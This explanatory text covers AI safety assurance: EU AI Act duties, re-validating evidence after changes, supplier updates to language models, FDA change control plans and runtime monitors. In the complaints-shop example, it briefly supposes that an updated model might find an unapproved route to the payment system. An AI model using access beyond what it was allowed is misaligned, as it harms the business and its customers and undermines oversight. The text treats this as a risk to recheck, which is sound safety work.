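The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose falls in a listed area such as employment, education, credit or critical infrastructure. The same language model is therefore usually part of a high-risk system when it is used in a program that ranks job applicants, but usually not when it answers customers' complaints.

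The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under the 2024 text, this includes:

- the tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, and the uses the provider forbids
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data.

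The provider has to keep this information up to date, although some open-source models are exempt. The information does not include error rates for any particular use, which the provider often cannot know. A company that builds a hiring program, for example, therefore has to measure them itself.

Responsibility can also move to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties. For example, a staffing agency that used the complaints program to rank applicants would become responsible for it. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore limit its duties by stating an assumption about use, as with a safety element out of context.

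The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For the listed purposes, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, including the duties that general-purpose model providers have had since August 2025, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports, and these may clarify some borderline cases.

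### What to do after a change

A test result describes one version of a component on one kind of input. Whether an engineer can keep it after a change depends on whether either of these has changed. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down everything that differs, including things nobody meant to change, such as a camera's height or a laboratory's speed.
2. Go through the context description and the interface specifications, and check again every assumption that the change could make false.
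3. Sort the old test results into those that still apply and those that do not.
4. Recompute every calculation or proof that links test results to harm.
5. Look for hazards that the old analysis did not contain, and prepare a way to return to the old version.

Skipping the second step is how software that was safe on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5.

| What changed | Assumptions to recheck | Evidence to keep | Links to recompute |
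|---|---|---|---|
| The context | Inputs, users, speeds and other protections | Results for separate conditions that still occur and look the same | Averages over conditions, frequency of dangerous situations, total risk |
| The component | What other parts assume about its outputs, including runs of errors | Hazard analysis, requirements, and test data that developers have not trained on | Everything that uses the component's test results |
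| Another part of the system | What that part and the component assume about each other | Tests of the component alone | How many errors, and in what order, lead to harm |

Separate results for each condition are more useful than an average, because engineers can reweight them for a new mix of conditions. For example, they could calculate the delivery robot's error rate outside a clinic from its error rates for walkers and wheelchair users. For a new environment, the interval Markov method can estimate whether the old error model still applies.

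The third row is the easiest to forget, because the component and its scores stay the same. In the stopped-car calculation, shortening the tracker's memory raised the bound on crashes by a factor of about 400, although the detector did not change.

Engineers can also reuse the structure of an argument, but they need new evidence for its numbers. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied Salay and colleagues' argument about stopped cars to a camera detector and a different set of recordings. Their bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per state, about 2,300 times the original. At ten states a second, it would permit 18 crashes an hour, which is far too loose to show that a car is safe.

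### A language model that its supplier updates

This procedure assumes that someone knows a change has happened. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that companies often build on another company's language model, which the supplier may update without notice. Unlike aircraft makers, who can freeze their software after certification, these companies can't freeze the model. Lee and colleagues add that instructions, tools and the documents a model can search also strongly influence its behaviour, so the procedure also applies when the company changes any of these itself.

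In one proposed pattern for arguing that a system remains safe after an update, the company has a procedure for approving and reversing changes, shows that the new version performs no worse than the old one on safety tests, and keeps its indicators within limits it set beforehand. The company also records who checked and approved the update.

Consider the online shop whose language model handles complaints. An ordinary program limits refunds, and the model is supposed to forward complaints about dangerous products to an employee. After an update, the evidence falls into several groups:

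- **Keep:** tests of the program that limits refunds, because the program is unchanged.
- **Recheck:** the assumption that the model has no other route to the payment system. A more capable version might find one that the old version could not use.
- **Repeat:** tests of how often the model fails to forward a dangerous complaint.
- **Recompute:** the number of customers who may be hurt because nobody warned them.

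Lee and colleagues' pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak if the test is small, so a company could pass by collecting little data. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 500 dangerous complaints and the new one misses 18 of another 500. The miss rate has almost doubled, from 2 to 3.6 per cent, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

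A better rule is to decide beforehand how much worse the new version may be, and to require evidence that it is within that margin. Lee and colleagues use such a rule elsewhere in the paper. If the shop allows one extra miss per 100 complaints about dangerous products, it needs roughly 2,400 such complaints per version to have an 80 per cent chance of approving an update that changes nothing. Few shops receive that many, so most would have to write artificial ones.

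Their own case study has a similar weakness. A model based on GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. In 200 artificial cases, the model and a person were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two people. If these are shares of cases, the difference is less than one case. The result also applies to one version of the model, so an update would make it out of date.

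A company that doesn't control updates can still buy access to a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, though suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. It can also run a fixed set of test complaints every day and treat a sudden change in the answers as a sign of an unannounced update. Or it can send all complaints to employees until the new version has passed its tests, which works only if it still has enough of them.

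The most reliable option is to move safety requirements out of the model and into parts that the company controls. The £50 refund limit still holds after any update that leaves its assumptions true, but the model's judgement of which complaints are dangerous will need new evidence after every update.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A manufacturer of medical devices has more control, because it usually decides when its model changes. In the United States, it normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application.

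Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan for changing a device with AI has three parts. The first describes the changes, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks.

A hypothetical device looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina and sends every positive result to a specialist. Its manufacturer wants to support a second type of camera.

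| Part of the plan | Entry for the second camera |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Retrain the model on photographs from both cameras; same patients, same disease, same specialist review |
| Method and pass marks | Test on 5,000 new photographs from each camera; find at least 90 per cent of diseased eyes with each; reject no more than 5 per cent of photographs; do not release if any test fails |
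| Benefits and risks | More clinics can use the device; accuracy with the first camera might fall; nurses might have to repeat more photographs |

The limit on rejected photographs exists because patients at the Thai clinics had to make extra journeys when their images were rejected. A plan that covered only accuracy would not address this problem.

A plan can't change what the device is for. If the manufacturer wanted to remove the specialist, it would have to submit a new application, because the plan's tests were designed for a device used with a specialist who would catch some of the errors. The EU AI Act treats planned changes similarly. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

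These plans reverse the usual order. The manufacturer chooses the pass marks before it sees the new model's results, so it isn't tempted to adjust the marks to fit them. But the plans work only for foreseeable changes. If a device were built on another company's language model, the supplier would also need to keep the model fixed until the manufacturer had finished its tests.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

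Contexts also change without anyone deciding to change the system. Roadworks move the lane markings, a hospital starts to admit different patients, or customers begin to word their complaints differently. The system therefore has to check that its assumptions still hold while it runs.

One kind of monitor checks whether the system is still in its operational design domain. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Its monitor could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check the light and look for fog. For the camera, engineers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave the permitted conditions and train a classifier to recognise the boundary. They must set the classifier to catch nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

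A novelty detector looks for unfamiliar things within the permitted conditions, such as a new type of vehicle. It compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of known objects. But networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network trained to separate cars from lorries might represent a lorry with steel pipes sticking out behind it as an ordinary lorry, in which case the detector would not flag it.

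Safety performance indicators work more slowly. Each is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case, and engineers use it to check whether the claim's assumptions still hold, as Schubert and colleagues explain. The motorway car could record how far away each stopped vehicle was when the detector first reported it. A late report could mean the detector has become worse or a bend hid the vehicle. The safety case assumes both are rare, so the indicator is useful either way. It can't count vehicles the detector never reports, so detecting those requires another source, such as radar.

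Suppose the safety case allows one late report in 1,000 encounters, and a fleet has 5,000 encounters a month, so engineers expect five late reports a month. If they investigate whenever a month has 12 or more, chance will cause a false alarm about once in 15 years. If the true rate doubles, they have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing in any month, so noticing will take about three months on average. If it quadruples, they will almost certainly notice in the first month. Indicators can therefore protect later users from a slow deterioration, but they do little to protect the people endangered by the first late reports.

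### Detectors that make mistakes themselves

The National Academies warn that these monitors are also fallible. According to their Finding 3-7, the validity of ML components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly for novelty detectors and operating-domain detectors. The training data must vary in every important way in which unfamiliar inputs will later differ from familiar ones.

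Salvi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to build a useful monitor. They trained several programs to predict, from conditions such as weather and brightness, when a camera detector would be unreliable, then tested them on images within the conditions they had approved. The table covers only misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught, as a share of all images | Dangerous misses left | Usable images rejected |
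|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' own | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but a car that used it would have to ignore its detector most of the time. Salvi and colleagues' monitor rejected few images and caught none of the dangerous misses. These figures do not support their claim of a better increase in safety without loss of availability. The researchers suggest that their approved conditions left little for a monitor to improve. The test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

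The National Academies suggest two measures that partly address their own warning, though both cover only what people can imagine beforehand. Engineers can repeat the test on held-back objects, adding more known novelties to the training data each time, then plot how the error rate falls and extend the curve. Separate teams can also collect the test data for the operating-domain detector, which makes it less likely that everyone forgets the same condition.

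Designers can also rely less on learned monitors. A satellite position and a map can establish whether a car is on a motorway, and a rain sensor can detect rain, without interpreting an image. These methods are easier to check, but they detect only some changes in context.

The National Academies' main answer is a continuing cycle in which engineers collect the novelties the system meets, retrain the component and extend the rest of the system to handle them. Some novelties will get through at first, so engineers should initially deploy the system where a miss does little harm. Each retraining produces a new version of the component, and engineers have to repeat the change procedure before releasing it.
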